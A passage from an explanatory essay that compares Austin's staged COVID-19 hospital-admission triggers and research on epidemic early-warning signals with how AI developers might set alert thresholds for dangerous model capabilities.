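Austin had four stages of restrictions, from blue (avoid large gatherings) to red (stay at home). The researchers next used local hospital data to estimate how each stage would affect transmission. They estimated that, if nobody were immune, each infected person would infect 2.29 others under blue and 1.02 under red. They also assigned each stage a daily cost ten times that of the stage below, so a day in red cost as much as 1,000 days in blue.

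Finally, they tried different triggers on 300 simulated epidemics, discarded any that broke the 95% requirement, and chose the cheapest of the rest. They checked the result on 300 new simulations. The chosen triggers were 10 admissions a day for yellow, 20 for orange and 120 for red. The table compares them with four alternatives.

| Rule | Trigger for the strictest stage | Chance of running out of intensive care beds | Median days in the strictest stage |
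|---|---|---|---|
| Austin's four stages | 120 admissions a day | 2.7% | 14 |
| Two stages only | 90 admissions a day | 1.7% | 65 |
| Four stages, based on all hospital beds | 200 admissions a day | 20% | 0 |
| France's rule | 60% of intensive care beds in use | 38% | 39 |
| Harvard's rule | 25 new cases a day per 100,000 people | 0% | 42 |

France's rule did worse than Austin's on both goals. Intensive care fills up late, so many more patients are already infected by the time 60% of the beds are in use. The two-stage system kept hospitals safe, but without the intermediate stages the city would have spent more than four times as long under its strictest restrictions.

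In October 2020 hospitals cut their estimate of available intensive care beds from 331 to 200, and the researchers lowered the triggers for orange and red. Austin entered red on 23 December. The number of intensive care patients peaked 20 days later at just under 200, so the system worked as intended, but with almost no margin. By March 2021 Austin's county had recorded 73 deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 161 across Texas, but the places differ in too many ways to credit the alerts with the whole gap.

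### An AI alert threshold by Austin's method

The earlier formula for the smallest safe buffer assumes smooth growth. Austin's method adds a required probability of success, which matters when growth is irregular.

In the earlier model, leading AI models appear every four months, improvements vary randomly in size, and the skill doubles every 3.6 months on average. The number of release gaps between the alert and danger thresholds then follows a Poisson distribution with mean $bT/\Delta$, where $b$ is the buffer between the thresholds in doublings, $T$ the doubling time and $\Delta$ the time between releases. The table shows the smallest buffer needed for safeguards to be ready in 95% of cases if danger begins at a sixteen-hour horizon, allowing two weeks for testing.

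| Testing and response | Total delay | Buffer needed | Alert threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test every six months, respond in six | 12.5 months | 8.6 doublings | 2 minutes |
| Test every model before release, respond in six months | 6.5 months | 5.3 doublings | 25 minutes |
| Test every model before release, respond in three months | 3.5 months | 3.3 doublings | 1.6 hours |

Only the last of these alerts is practical, because the other two fall in the range of task lengths where difficulty for models barely changes. At this rate of growth, a lower threshold can't make up for the delay, so the company has to test and respond faster. Trotter and colleagues reached much the same conclusion about vaccines.

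These figures depend on the assumed pattern of releases, just as Austin's depended on its epidemic model. Austin had better inputs, because hospitals can count their beds, while the level at which an AI skill becomes dangerous is an expert estimate. Austin's researchers also checked their assumptions against new data every week. The city's restrictions slowed the virus, but most AI safeguards limit what users can do with a skill without slowing its growth. A staged response works best for AI if at least one stage, such as a pause in training, slows that growth.

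### Signs of an outbreak before cases rise

All these rules trigger an alert only after cases start to rise, and wastewater testing can at best detect the rise some days sooner. Some researchers have tried to use changes in how case numbers fluctuate to predict outbreaks before they begin.

The method depends on $R$, the average number of people each case infects under current conditions. When $R$ is below 1, a case brought in from elsewhere may infect a few people, but the chain dies out. Including the first case, a chain has $1/(1-R)$ cases on average, or two when $R$ is 0.5 and ten when it is 0.9. As $R$ approaches 1, chains take longer to die out, which researchers call critical slowing down. The variance of case numbers then rises, and so does their autocorrelation, meaning that each week's count is more like the last. If variance and autocorrelation are both rising, $R$ may be close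 to 1 even though cases are still few.

Delecroix, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The potential of resilience indicators to anticipate infectious disease outbreaks*, reviewed 37 studies of these indicators, more than half of which used only simulated data. All but one found significant signs of slowing down before an outbreak began or ended. But sensitivity ranged from 3% to 100%, and only one study reported a false positive rate. Only ten gave a lead time, ranging from 10 days to 68 months. Delecroix and colleagues also suspect that researchers are more likely to publish successes.

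The best results come from slow changes. A combination of indicators could have given four years' warning of England's 2004 mumps outbreak. In the first test of the theory on a real resurgence of malaria, *Early warning signals of malaria resurgence in Kericho, Kenya* (Harris, Hay and Drake, 2020) found signs 6 to 24 months ahead. But false alarms can be common. For whooping cough in the United States, the method flagged nearly all of the 37 states that had outbreaks, but also 30% to 50% of the 12 that did not.

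COVID-19 was a harder test because conditions changed within weeks. Dablander, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2022), in *Overlapping timescales obscure early warning signals of the second COVID-19 wave*, calculated ten indicators for the period before the second wave in 27 European countries. Most fell when theory predicted a rise. Cases from the first wave were still declining when $R$ began to climb again, and the decline hid the expected signal. In simulations, the indicators worked well if $R$ stayed low for 200 days between waves. With 25 days, which was closer to what happened in Europe, the standard statistical test almost never detected the coming wave.

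In *Performance of early warning signals for disease re-emergence*, Proverbio, Kemp and colleagues (2022) sorted ten countries and regions by how well they met the assumptions of early warning theory. They scored each indicator on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Variance scored about 0.7 in the six places that best met the assumptions, and 0.2 or less in the other four. The longest lead time was five days, in Luxembourg, which had a small population and very extensive testing. The theory predicts no warning if a large random event causes the outbreak, and there are no earlier case counts to analyse when a virus has just jumped from animals.

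This method is unlikely to give warning of dangerous AI skills. It depends on a system returning to a stable state after a disturbance and moving slowly towards a tipping point. A skill that doubles every few months has no stable state to return to. The dangerous threshold is also a level of possible harm, not a tipping point in the skill itself, so there is no particular reason to expect test scores to fluctuate more as a model approaches it.

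There are also too few models to measure. Most of the disease studies on real data had 120 to 360 monthly counts, while Nguyen and Fithian's analysis of time horizons covered 26 models. Checkpoints saved during training would provide many more measurements, but in the Pythia runs a skill could appear between two neighbouring checkpoints.

Dablander and colleagues suggest that estimating $R$ directly may take as few resources as watching for fluctuations, and be more reliable. AI testers can likewise measure the skill directly, for example by counting the steps of an attack that a model completes.
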